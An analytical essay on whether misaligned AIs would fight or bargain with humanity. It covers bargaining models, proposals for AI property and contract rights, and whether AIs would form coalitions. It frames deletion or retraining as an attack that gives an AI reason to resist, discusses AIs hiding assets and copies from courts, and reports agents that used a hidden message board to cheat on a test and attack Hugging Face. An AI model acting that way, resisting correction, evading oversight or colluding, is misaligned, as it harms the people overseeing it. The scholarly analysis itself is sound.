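Many of the usual limits on war depend on the two sides having similar things to lose. Armies may spare enemy civilians partly to protect their own, but AIs may have no civilians, farms or cities to protect. Their data centres may also be inside human cities, where attacking them would kill people.

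This is a good reason to think that a war would be terrible, but a weaker reason to expect one. In Fearon's model, a more destructive war gives both sides more reason to make a deal. AIs that learned from human writing would also know about coastlines and the Geneva Conventions, which would help the two sides recognise limits on the fighting. But if AIs spared human civilians, people would have no AI civilians to spare in return.

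### When one side is overwhelmingly stronger

Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs whose power is roughly comparable to humanity's. He thinks strategic models don't apply to a conflict as lopsided as a person stepping on an anthill, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. If an AI were certain to win a war over something worth 100, and would lose only 0.1 by fighting, it would refuse any deal that gave it less than 99.9.

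Even 0.1% of a vast amount of resources could be plenty for people. An AI that left the Earth its sunlight, for example, would give up a far smaller share of the Sun's energy than that. If it would lose more by killing everyone than it would gain from the sunlight, it would do better to leave people alone. But this works only if people can make the AI lose something by taking what it wants. Builders don't negotiate with ants, because the ants can't stop them from building over the nest.

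Goldstein describes human-level power as a wide band in the middle of the range of AI abilities, but another reader of his introduction disagreed. If the band is narrow, AIs might pass through it too quickly for any negotiation to matter. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that Cappelen and colleagues have not substantiated their claim that extremely powerful AIs would enter destructive conflict with humanity. The bargaining model can't settle that dispute because it is about when a fight is worth avoiding, and an extremely powerful AI might not have to fight.

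### Trade and war between states

Goldstein suggests that more trade between humans and AIs would make peace more valuable to both. He cites political scientists' trade disruption hypothesis, which holds that countries are less likely to fight their trading partners because war would interrupt trade. He also mentions the related idea that a rising power has less reason to demand new terms if it is already benefiting from trade.

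In the ten-year example, suppose war would also end trade worth 10 to each side. Humans would then expect only 20 from striking first, and the AI only 65.5 from fighting a year later, so a peaceful deal could leave humans with as much as 34.5. If machines have replaced the humans' side of the trade by then, the most humans can get falls back to 24.5. Humans would still do better not to attack, since war would cost them the trade, but the AI would no longer lose anything if the trade ended.

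Political scientists dispute how much of the peace between trading partners is due to trade. Countries that expect to fight may trade less, so causation could partly run the other way. Even if trade does strongly reduce war between states, that would be limited evidence about AIs, because states usually can't replace the people of the country they trade with.

The First World War is the best-known example of trade failing to prevent war. Germany traded heavily with Britain and Russia in 1914, but German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Fearon points out that even without invading anyone, a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which Austria-Hungary saw as a threat to its stability. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but the promise would not have been credible, because Austria-Hungary would have had to accept whatever Russia did once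 it was stronger.

Fearon doesn't think Germany's fear of Russia's growth caused the First World War by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria-Hungary's demands on Serbia. Their fear made them more willing to risk war, and poor information about what others would do increased that risk. Preventive attacks can also be limited. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, and governments might bomb a data centre for similar reasons.

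### Treaties and battles on the American frontier

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) examines a conflict in which one side became much stronger. It considers why white settlers and Native Americans mostly negotiated over land at first and then increasingly fought. From 1790 to 1840, treaties outnumbered battles in every decade, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next three decades, there were more battles than treaties. In 1871, Congress decided not to ratify any more treaties with Native Americans.

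The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* summarises the explanation that people fight more when fighting gets cheaper or negotiating gets harder. Negotiating was harder with the Plains tribes because they followed the bison herds and had more trouble enforcing claims to land than the eastern tribes, who were mostly farmers with clear land rights. Settlers had once needed to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias, but a standing army later fought for them at the taxpayers' expense, and its officers could win promotion through war.

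Lower costs of fighting aren't enough to cause a war in Fearon's model. If the stronger side's costs fall from 10 to zero in the first example, the bargaining range shrinks, but deals between 60 and 70 are still possible. The range can disappear if the people who choose war gain from the fighting itself. If they gain 15, they demand at least 75, but the other side will give up at most 70. This helps to explain why it mattered who paid for the army. Fearon leaves such cases out of his model, although he thinks they are very important in practice.

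Goldstein suggests that politicians might attack AIs to distract voters from lost jobs or other troubles. He compares this to Argentina's 1982 war over the Falklands, which some scholars regard as a diversion from problems at home. An AI might also start a war if it could fight using machines that someone else had paid for.

The frontier record supports the idea that incentives matter, but it can't show that the army was decisive, because weapons, railways, the number of settlers and the clarity of land rights all changed over the same decades. Counting treaties as peaceful trade is also questionable. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) concludes that the government used its military superiority to pay less for Native American land.

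Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020) model this coercion in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*. Settlers first choose how much violence to use, the Native American group resists, and the settlers then make an offer for the land. If the group rejects it, war follows. The settlers use violence before the negotiation to lower the price. The more the group depends on the settlers' economy, the more likely the settlers are to buy the land instead of seizing it. So economic dependence can reduce the chance of open war while leaving the weaker side vulnerable to exploitation.

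Even a signed treaty between humans and AIs could fail if the stronger party broke it and the weaker one couldn't enforce it, as clearly happened to the Santee Sioux of Minnesota. In 1851 they sold 24 million acres to the United States for $1.41 million, or about six cents an acre. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* describes how the government then failed to pay what it had promised. In 1862, after a crop failure and the arrival of thousands of settlers, the Santee tried to take the land back by force. They lost within about a month, and the government hanged 38 of the prisoners. History News Network's *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* (2010) rejects the essay's broader claim that the federal government was to blame for the frontier's culture of violence.

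### Goldstein's remedies

To reduce disagreement about who would win, Goldstein recommends better tests of military ability, more research into how AIs work internally, war games, and AIs that analyse evidence the way people do. These measures would help if the danger were overconfidence, but could make things worse if it were a shift in power. A government might conclude from an accurate test that it had only a year left to win.

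Goldstein's remedy for power shifts is to limit how fast AIs improve and to stop them from improving other AIs. This addresses the cause directly, and humans can decide not to build the stronger rival, an option Austria-Hungary lacked in 1914. But a country that held back would worry about countries that didn't. An AI that was already powerful might also resist the limit, and Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right to it shifts power.

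*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a similar problem between states, in which the United States gains a decisive military advantage from AI and wants to convince its adversaries that it won't abuse it. If the adversaries are very confident that it would, a credible promise may take technical breakthroughs and a great deal of policy effort. If they are unsure, more modest measures might reassure them enough that they don't attack. That is mildly encouraging for humans and AIs, but a new AI has a much shorter record to examine than a government does, and its good behaviour while it is weak doesn't show how it would behave once it is stronger.

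Goldstein suggests creating focal points by separating civilian AIs from military ones and perhaps giving AIs physical bodies or a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. He also revives a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard for published "price lists", which might match each human city with a cluster of AI computers so that each side would know what it would lose by attacking. But if the AIs keep backups elsewhere, losing a cluster would hurt them much less than losing a city would hurt humans. A territory would also give AIs somewhere to build factories and weapons, so granting it might cause the shift in power that people were trying to avoid.

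Some of these proposals conflict. Goldstein suggests an AI state, but he also wants to make it harder for AIs to act together, for example by giving them different designs and encouraging them to identify with existing countries. An AI state would make a deal easier to reach because people would know whom to negotiate with, but it would also make the AIs a more formidable enemy if the deal failed.

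Goldstein would also give AIs property and contract rights, so that they would have more trade to lose in a conflict, and let them take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. He bases the case for political participation on the democratic peace, the thesis that democracies almost never fight each other. The evidence for this thesis comes entirely from human democracies, where no group can double its vote overnight. AIs that could copy themselves might outvote people within days unless the constitution limited their votes. If it did, people would have to rely on the AIs to respect that limit even after the AIs became strong enough to ignore it.

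## Whether law and property rights would protect humans

Goldstein and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, developed the proposal to give AIs property and contract rights. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that existing law pushes humans and misaligned AIs towards war, and that giving AIs a few ordinary commercial rights could make peace the better choice for both. They assume that AIs will keep finding something worth buying from people. Guive Assadi recommends similar rights for a reason that would still apply if people had nothing to sell.

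### What the law gives AI systems

In 2026, AI systems have no legal rights or duties. They belong to the companies that make them, which may copy, alter, restrict or delete them, and the courts will back the owner. If a customer refuses to pay an AI for a job, the AI can't sue. In *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2025) that if Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took coins from an OpenAI model's cryptocurrency wallet, the law would treat the coins as already his. Filan asked whether AIs could rely on reputation instead of legal rights, as people often do in small dealings. Salib replied that reputation works best in close-knit groups whose members deal with one another repeatedly, and that a complex economy also needs courts.

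Companies aren't human and often have different goals from their customers, but they can make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs these private law rights. An AI that could make contracts but not own anything would lose whatever it earned, and if anyone could destroy it without paying damages, other parties could threaten it. Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy or improve themselves freely, which could upset the balance of power, or keep their workings private, which could hide a change in that balance. They take no firm position on whether AIs should be able to vote.

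### Why both sides would attack

Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as two players in a game. They consider AIs of moderate power, which people can't reliably control but could defeat in a war. A company does better with an AI that shares 80% of its goals than with one that shares 40%, so it will want to delete or retrain the one that shares 40%. Either would prevent that AI from achieving most of its current goals, so it has a reason to resist.

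An attack in this game is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, since a partly defeated opponent could strike back. Shutting down or retraining the AI counts as an attack by humans.

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs hold back** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

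The numbers are invented. Only their order matters, and that order is also an assumption. If a surprise attack destroyed so much that the winner was left with less than 3,000, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't deter them, because they own nothing and expect deletion anyway.

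### Why a right not to be deleted is fragile

The law could forbid owners to delete an AI but still let them make it work almost entirely for human purposes. Salib and Goldstein call this exploitation, and in their example it gives humans a payoff of 3,500 and the AIs 1,500. Humans exploit the AIs because leaving them alone would give humans only 3,000. There is no war because the AIs would get only 1,000 by fighting, so they obey.

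This peace depends on humans treating the AIs rather badly. If people left the AIs alone instead, the AIs would get more by attacking (5,000) than by staying peaceful (3,000).

The peace also depends on the exact size of the payoffs. Let $M$ be what humans get by attacking AIs that don't fight back, and let $t$ be the part of it that the new right transfers to the AIs. The AIs obey only if $t > 1000$. Humans prefer exploiting the AIs to leaving them alone only if $M - t > 3000$. Both conditions can hold only if

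$$M > 4000.$$

With $M = 5000$, any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 prevents war. With $M = 3999$, even the minimum transfer of 1,000 leaves humans with only 2,999, so no transfer satisfies both sides. Without the right, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because 3,999 is more than 3,000. Nobody could measure the costs of a war with AIs precisely enough to know which of these cases applied.

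Salib and Goldstein also doubt that AIs would believe the promise. The right takes from humans whatever it gives to AIs, so humans would always have a reason to withdraw it, especially if they expected AIs to grow stronger. AIs that foresaw this would attack, as they would have without the right.

### How contracts change the payoffs

Ordinary trade can also be a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that already has the goods or the money does better by giving nothing in return. In Salib and Goldstein's version, each side gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does. If only one side cheats, it gets 5 and the victim gets 0. But if the victim can sue, each ends up with 2 after damages and legal costs, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

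Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a serious breach there might be no courts left to enforce it. They could instead make many small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own purposes. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, slightly more than the value of a successful surprise attack. Unlike a right not to be deleted, a right to make contracts lets both sides get richer through trade, so humans have less reason to take it away. Barnett adds that AIs with legal freedoms could pursue their goals openly and would have less incentive to deceive people.

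Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of the model and write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if both sides are very patient. If $\delta$ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, an endless series of trades is worth

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}.$$

This is more than 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000. The condition is easier to meet when trade is frequent. If they trade daily, a discount factor of 0.9994 per day is about 0.80 per year, but if they trade once a year, hardly anyone would be patient enough.

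A less visible assumption is that an attacker's total payoff is the same whenever it attacks, as if it lost everything it had earned from earlier trade. In the article's appendix, a three-round example has cooperation earning 4 a round, or 12 in total, while a lone attacker gets 10. But if an AI cooperates for two rounds, keeps the 8 it has earned, and attacks in the last round, it ends up with 18. Humans could do the same calculation, so both sides would want to attack in the last round, and each would then have a reason to attack earlier.

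The peace is therefore much more secure if neither side can foresee a last worthwhile trade. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that the game must have no fixed end. But AIs might be able to predict roughly when robots would replace the last useful human workers, which would give them something close to a fixed end.

Even in the favourable version, mutual attack remains stable, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Each side therefore has to trust the other. Let $W$ be the value of long-run trade to each side, and $q$ the probability that the other side will cooperate. If both make a single choice at the start, cooperating is better when

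$$qW > 5000q + 1000(1-q), \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \frac{1000}{W-4000}.$$

| Value of long-run trade, $W$ | Confidence needed that the other side will cooperate |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 20% |
| 14,000 | 10% |

With 1,667 expected trades, peace is barely possible, and only if the two sides trust each other almost completely. With several thousand, they could be quite suspicious of each other and still cooperate. This supports Salib and Goldstein's view that large gains from trade favour peace, but it also means that their argument depends heavily on how long people will have something to sell.

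There is some evidence that trade reduces hostility between groups. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging about trade between people who remain useful to each other, but humans and AIs may not remain useful to each other.

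### Very powerful AIs and the timing of rights

Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trade. If AIs are already this powerful when people first consider giving them rights, they write, "We are dead either way." They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful for this to be true, since even people who were certain to lose could destroy things the AI wanted.

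However, trade could stop protecting people even if AIs were not all-powerful. Salib and Goldstein rely on Noah Smith's argument about comparative advantage, which works only while AIs are short of something people can live without, such as computer chips. They accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a powerful AI would solve its energy shortage, perhaps with fusion reactors. But an AI with an unlimited goal, such as finding ever more prime numbers, might have a use for all the new energy too.

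Rights could also make a war worse by delaying it. A moderately powerful AI might trade peacefully, grow rich, and spend its money on weapons or research until it no longer needed peace. Humans would then lose a war they might have won earlier. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and they would have to keep records of how they used computing power. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped an AI escape control, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. Salib and Goldstein also suggest an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips, which would hurt AIs much more than people.

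These rules make sense, and AIs with money and licences to lose would have a reason to obey them. But a fine deters an AI only if the AI expects that someone could collect it, and courts would struggle to do so if the AI could secretly move its money and a copy of itself elsewhere.

Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs rights before they reach moderate power, as soon as the AIs can use those rights to their own benefit. They compare AIs that aren't ready to children, whose contracts the law usually lets them cancel. For example, one customer talked a company's chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. By granting rights early, people would give up some of what weak AIs produced when they could have kept it all, and that sacrifice would help show that they were sincere.

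A common worry is that people could never take back rights they had granted to AIs. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would probably unite to override those rights after a failed AI uprising. But that possibility gives peaceful AIs reason to fear losing their rights for something other AIs did. The rights would be more credible if the law punished only the AIs responsible, but frightened governments might not make that distinction.

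### Who would pay to build an AI with rights?

Training an advanced AI is expensive, so a company might not build one that could keep its own wages. In a later interview, *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) asked Assadi why people would build AIs with such rights. Assadi recalled that Filan had asked Salib whether the idea was a disguised pause on AI development. Assadi answered that a company could train its AIs to hand over their wages willingly, or the law could give the company a share of their earnings. If companies couldn't train AIs to share their wages, his proposal would work as a pause, but only where alignment was difficult.

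Assadi counts this as an advantage, because companies would profit only from AIs that wanted to pay them back. Under the present system, a company gets the income from an AI that might rebel, but everyone shares the danger. He told Filan that in a debate in Virginia's legislature after Nat Turner's slave rebellion, somebody compared slavery to a tiger farm, which might be profitable but endangered the neighbours.

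Filan objected that a company able to make an AI give up its wages could probably make it safe in other ways too, so property rights would add little protection. Assadi agreed that they would be much less useful if alignment were guaranteed forever, but he expects later generations of AIs to drift from the values of the first. Property rights would then protect people from AIs that no longer shared those values. This answers the objection if the drift is slow, but it is a weaker answer for an AI that pays its debts to gain trust while waiting for an opportunity.

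### How robbing humans could threaten AIs

Assadi estimates that Alaskans' property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because taking it would make everyone else fear losing their own property. People who expect to lose their property work and invest less, so even the winners would have less to buy.

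Confiscation has damaged trade before. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, because nobody could recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. Assadi's main example is Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks took over industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of world war, so confiscation can't explain the whole collapse, but it almost certainly made it worse.

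In these cases, the victims were producing things that other people needed. Filan pointed out that an economy might lose nothing by confiscating the property of humans who no longer produced anything. AIs could adopt a rule that only useful workers keep their property. Assadi replied that AIs that are useful now will eventually become obsolete too. Suppose humans are the least capable group, followed by A, B and C AIs in order of increasing ability. The A AIs still work, but they can foresee being replaced by better systems. If the other AIs take humans' property because humans are no longer useful, the A AIs have reason to expect the same treatment once they too have only their savings.

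The fear of being next wouldn't have to be strong to protect people, provided they owned little. Suppose humans own a share $h$ of all wealth, AIs own the rest, and robbing humans would reduce the value of the AIs' own wealth by a fraction $f$. Ignoring the cost of a fight, the robbery makes AIs as a group poorer if

$$f > \frac{h}{1-h}.$$

If humans own 10% of everything, AIs would have to lose at least 11% of the value of their own property for robbing humans to be unprofitable. If humans own 0.1%, a loss of slightly over 0.1% is enough. This is a strength of Assadi's argument, because human wealth could become a tiny share of the total, hardly worth the disruption of taking it. But if every AI were certain that only humans were at risk, $f$ would be zero, and robbery would be profitable however little humans owned.

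AIs that could upgrade themselves indefinitely might never fear becoming obsolete. Assadi suggested to Filan that people could perhaps also be upgraded. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade, since engineers could design them for it. Assadi also argued that even AIs that didn't fear becoming obsolete would have to consider other AIs. In one example they discussed, the strongest AIs do 60% of the work and weaker ones do 40%. If the strongest AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages.

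Filan replied that the strongest AIs might destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck the computers first, and noted that computers are easier to ruin than land. Neither could settle how well owners would protect such valuable machines. Either way, the weaker AIs would make the threat to protect themselves, and they might accept a guarantee of safety that excluded humans.

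### Living on property

In the future Assadi describes, people live on property income after their labour becomes worthless. They no longer own the AIs, but they can own land, chip makers, the companies that build AIs and most other kinds of business. AIs earn more than people and invest their savings, so they eventually own most of the economy. People could still live well. Someone with $400,000 in shares that return 5% a year after inflation would have an income of $20,000 a year.

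Property rights would not support people who own nothing. Anyone without savings when the economy became fully automated would need family, charity or a state pension. Governments could give everyone shares in advance or pay everyone an income from taxes on AI businesses. But the AIs would then have to respect a continuing public claim on their profits, which is more demanding than not taking other people's property.

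Pensioners already live this way. Younger workers could vote to seize the savings of everyone over 80, but no rich country does anything like it. Workers have reasons not to, since most hope to grow old themselves, many love their parents, and old people vote. Taking everyone's savings at 80 would also give workers less reason to save. An AI might fear becoming obsolete much as a worker expects to grow old, but it wouldn't have human parents, and people might not keep enough political influence to defend their pensions. Assadi doesn't want to rely much on the comparison, because people have particular customs about how to treat the old.

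An obsolete AI also has different needs from a retired person. It could store itself on a cheap disk and wait for years, while a person has to eat every day. An AI planning for its retirement might therefore care about keeping its shares but not about the price of food.

### A new rule that protects only AIs

AIs could try to keep the benefits of property while excluding humans from ownership. Assadi considers three alternatives to the existing rules: property for a single superintelligence, property only for AIs that are exceptionally good at coordinating, and property for all AIs but no humans.

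He accepts that a single AI able to do everything itself would have no reason to preserve anyone else's rights. He thinks there is a 5–10% chance of the kind of rapid software self-improvement that might produce such an AI.

Assadi points out that people could draw many obvious lines through the world's population, and that most of them never lead to war. This is a reply to the argument that a rule for AIs alone seems easier to agree on because the line between AIs and humans is obvious. AIs that had worked for years in mixed organisations might have closer ties to some humans than to rival AIs. Giving AIs rights would also make the line less important and avoid the grievance that all AIs would share if they were denied rights.

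Switching to a rule that let AIs seize human property would be risky for them even if most of them preferred it. Human and AI property would be mixed in the same companies, loans and contracts, so seizing the human part would leave lenders and shareholders unsure what they owned. AIs would also have to agree on who counted as an AI, and some cases, such as a digital copy of a human brain, might be classed either way. Each uncertain case would give somebody a reason to keep the old rule. These problems would be worst in a sudden seizure and much smaller if AIs could prepare for years by buying out human owners and writing new contracts among themselves.

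The United States' treatment of the Cherokees is a worrying precedent because it suggests that a society can rob outsiders while keeping property secure for its own members. In the 1830s, the country took the land of the Cherokees, who had treaties with the federal government and had adopted modern farming. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers and the later wars were costly. But white Americans kept buying land and investing with little fear that the government would treat them the same way.

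Assadi contrasts Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokees with Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, which he considers economically rational. Jefferson wanted Native Americans to adopt modern farming so that they would need less land, perhaps a tenth as much, and the government could then obtain the rest. Assadi described this to Filan as a "semi-coerced sale". AIs that followed Jefferson's example would leave people alive and with some property, but take most of what they had.

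Most of Assadi's favourable examples also show only partial protection. Some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. Conquerors kept these rulers partly because doing so made the country easier to govern, but AIs might not need human help to govern.

The remaining alternative would protect only agents that can coordinate at the AIs' level. People exclude animals from their property system, and AIs might likewise find human contracts too primitive to bother with. Assadi replies that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that ants can't understand an offer. Humans can understand offers, and large differences in sophistication don't usually prevent trade. For example, Amazon doesn't seize the cart of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though he may never understand the software and legal arrangements it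 uses.

The ice-cream seller has the police and other citizens on his side, so his safety is weak evidence about people facing AIs that control the police. Filan thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had already made every great leap in the ability to coordinate. Assadi answered that AIs unable to make the next leap would fear exclusion too, and that even those that made it might worry about the leap after that. This reply depends on AIs thinking several generations ahead.

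People don't reliably think this way themselves. Filan noted that many people who expect AIs to become more powerful than humans still eat pigs, which sets a bad example of how to treat a weaker species. Assadi said that pigs don't follow a rule against killing either, and that most people have never considered what example they are setting for AIs. AIs, by contrast, would know from the start that stronger AIs were coming.

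Property rights could also break down without AIs agreeing to end them. Filan supposed that each AI had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and that one seizure would make others more likely. With 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would seize property is $1 - 0.995^{100}$, or about 39%. Assadi hoped that other AIs would stop the thief to protect the system. He put the risk of something like human extinction or slavery at 5–10% even if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

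### Losing property lawfully

AIs could legally acquire most of what people need by outbidding them for it. In an invented example, a hectare of farmland feeds five people and rents for $500 a year, which adds $100 to each person's yearly food costs. If an AI company will pay $50,000 a year to cover the hectare with solar panels, farmers have to match the offer, and the land cost rises to $10,000 a person. Someone living on $6,000 a year from investments can then no longer afford to eat. Landowners would grow richer, and the company's shareholders might too, but people with few assets could starve even if the courts enforced every contract.

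New technology might let farmers grow far more food on less land. Investments might also pay more as the economy grew, though a small saver's income might not keep up with the price of land. Governments could reserve farmland for food or guarantee everyone a basic ration. These ordinary policies would work if people still had the power to pass and enforce them.

Taxes could have a similar effect. Under a 3% yearly tax on land value, a family whose home stands on land worth $1 million would owe $30,000 a year. An AI company that earns 8% on similar land could easily pay, but a family with no income would have to sell. Because the law would treat every owner alike, it would alarm AIs much less than an open seizure of human property. Assadi's argument is strongest for seizures that frighten other owners, and this tax would frighten only owners whose land earns little.

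An obsolete AI that owned idle land would have the same reason as the family to oppose the tax, and AIs that expected to become obsolete might want constitutional limits on taxing savings. But an AI could move its savings into assets with lower taxes, or rent out all its land, because it doesn't need to live there. People can't give up all the land they use, so they would need a tax exemption for homes and farms, and most AIs would have no need to support one.

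## Whether many AI systems would restrain one another or combine

If AIs acted together, most of the protections that optimists describe would disappear. People could no longer move to a gentler AI as they do in Thompson's model, and the AIs would have little reason to fear that robbing humans would endanger their own property. Barnett's argument therefore depends on AIs staying divided, at least over what to do with humans.

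### What AIs have in common

Barnett expects some AIs to coordinate much better than people can, but he sees no reason for all of them to unite against all humans, because being AIs does not give them a shared interest. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants to prove theorems would compete for the same electricity, and neither would gain from the other's success. Each would see humans as another party with different goals, and possibly as a useful ally. Each would also want protection from theft by other AIs, so it would have a reason to support the courts that protect people.

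Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an improved AI would threaten the original much as smarter-than-human AIs threaten humans, so most AIs that could improve themselves would have good reasons not to. An AI with reason to fear its own improved version should have at least as much reason to fear an unrelated AI.

An invented example shows how far AIs' fear of one another might protect people. Suppose three AIs own 30 units of wealth each and humans own 10 in total. If the AIs rob the humans together, each gains a little over 3. If two of them rob the third, each gains 15, so every AI has reason to fear the other two. But the third AI would fight back harder than the humans. If robbing it costs the two attackers 25 in total, each gains only 2.5. If robbing the humans costs the three AIs 1 in total, each gains 3. The AIs could then agree to rob the humans without trusting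 one another about anything else.

A commenter on *Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, a post linking to an essay by Robin Hanson, argues that the sides would naturally form as all AIs against all humans. Other coalitions are possible, such as humans and most AIs against one AI, but their members would have to wonder which of them would be targeted next. The commenter points out that European colonisers ganged up on native peoples even while fighting each other.

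The colonial record is less one-sided than that. The Tlaxcalans fought beside Cortés against the Aztecs, and France and Britain competed for Native American allies for decades. These were mixed coalitions of the kind Barnett expects. But by 1763 France had given up nearly all its territory on the North American mainland, and its former allies could no longer play one empire against the other. British commanders had already begun cutting the gifts that had helped maintain good relations with Native Americans, and a major war followed.

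### Copies and promises

Copies of one model start with the same dispositions, but their goals can still conflict. If two copies both aim to increase the number of paperclips in the world, they share a goal, but if each aims to increase its own bank balance, they are rivals. Companies often give copies competing jobs, such as setting prices for neighbouring shops.

A plot among AIs is easier to keep secret if they are copies of the same model. Suppose a plot needs 100 AIs, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it to humans. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 99%. With 1,000 AIs, the chance falls to about 0.004% for independent AIs but stays at 99% for copies. Copying would help people just as much if the model tended to report plots, because nearly every copy would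 report them.

To combine against humans, AIs with different goals would have to trust one another's promises. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* mentions two standard reasons to think they could. They might inspect each other's code, and they might reason that a sufficiently similar AI will make the same choice they do, so that choosing to cooperate makes it likely that the other will too.

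AIs could go further and merge. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* suggests that they might jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between their own, and that this would be easier for AIs with simple goals. For example, a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser could build a machine that divides all metal equally between the two products. Neither would then have to trust the other, which would solve the commitment problem that can lead to war.

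Today's AIs would find this difficult. Even their developers can't read a model's goals from its parameters. An AI that could do so would still have to check that its rival was actually running the model it had shown, and each side would have to make sure that the other had not tampered with the successor. Much more capable AIs might manage all of this.

*Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* points out that it is odd to expect AIs to cooperate with us but not with each other. *Why do they collude with each other* includes one reason AIs might side with some group of humans instead. Humans can rely more on legal institutions, so an AI that deals with them may get an enforceable contract, while its partners in a coup can offer only promises. But an AI without legal rights can't use this advantage, and the advantage lasts only as long as courts can enforce their judgments against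 AIs.

### How many sides there are today

No developer is currently far ahead. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scores models from three developers at about 67 on an index of coding ability and the leading model at 70. A balance among AIs is more plausible in this market than it would be if one developer were years ahead, although a small gap in coding scores is weak evidence of who would win a war.

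The market is also concentrated. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which AIs run a simulated vending-machine business, ranks 63 models, and four developers made all of the top ten. Each developer can run a huge number of copies of a model. When someone asked Barnett how many different AIs he expected, he compared the question to counting ants, since a colony can be counted as many individuals or as one unit. If copies of a model act as one unit, the number of independent parties may be closer to four than to the millions of copies.

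In July 2026, a large group of AI agents combined without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents separately on a very hard cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them made contact through a hidden message board, where they shared over 70,000 messages and files and set up a hierarchy. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of their findings that the agents used the board to help each other cheat on the test, and that the attack grew out of this.

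The agent that created the board handed its work to a better-resourced successor when its computing budget was running out. Salib's argument gives little reason to expect this from an AI that cared mainly about itself, but the handoff makes sense for one that cared about finishing the task. The incident shows that AIs can find each other, divide up work and break rules together. But these agents came from one developer and had the same assignment, so they had a common interest from the start. The incident is much weaker evidence that AIs with conflicting goals would unite, or that any of them would want to fight humanity.

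### Fixing prices without an agreement

AIs with opposing interests can also learn to cooperate at other people's expense. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for rival firms in runs of 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents could see past prices and their own sales, but they couldn't communicate and weren't told that their competitor was an AI.

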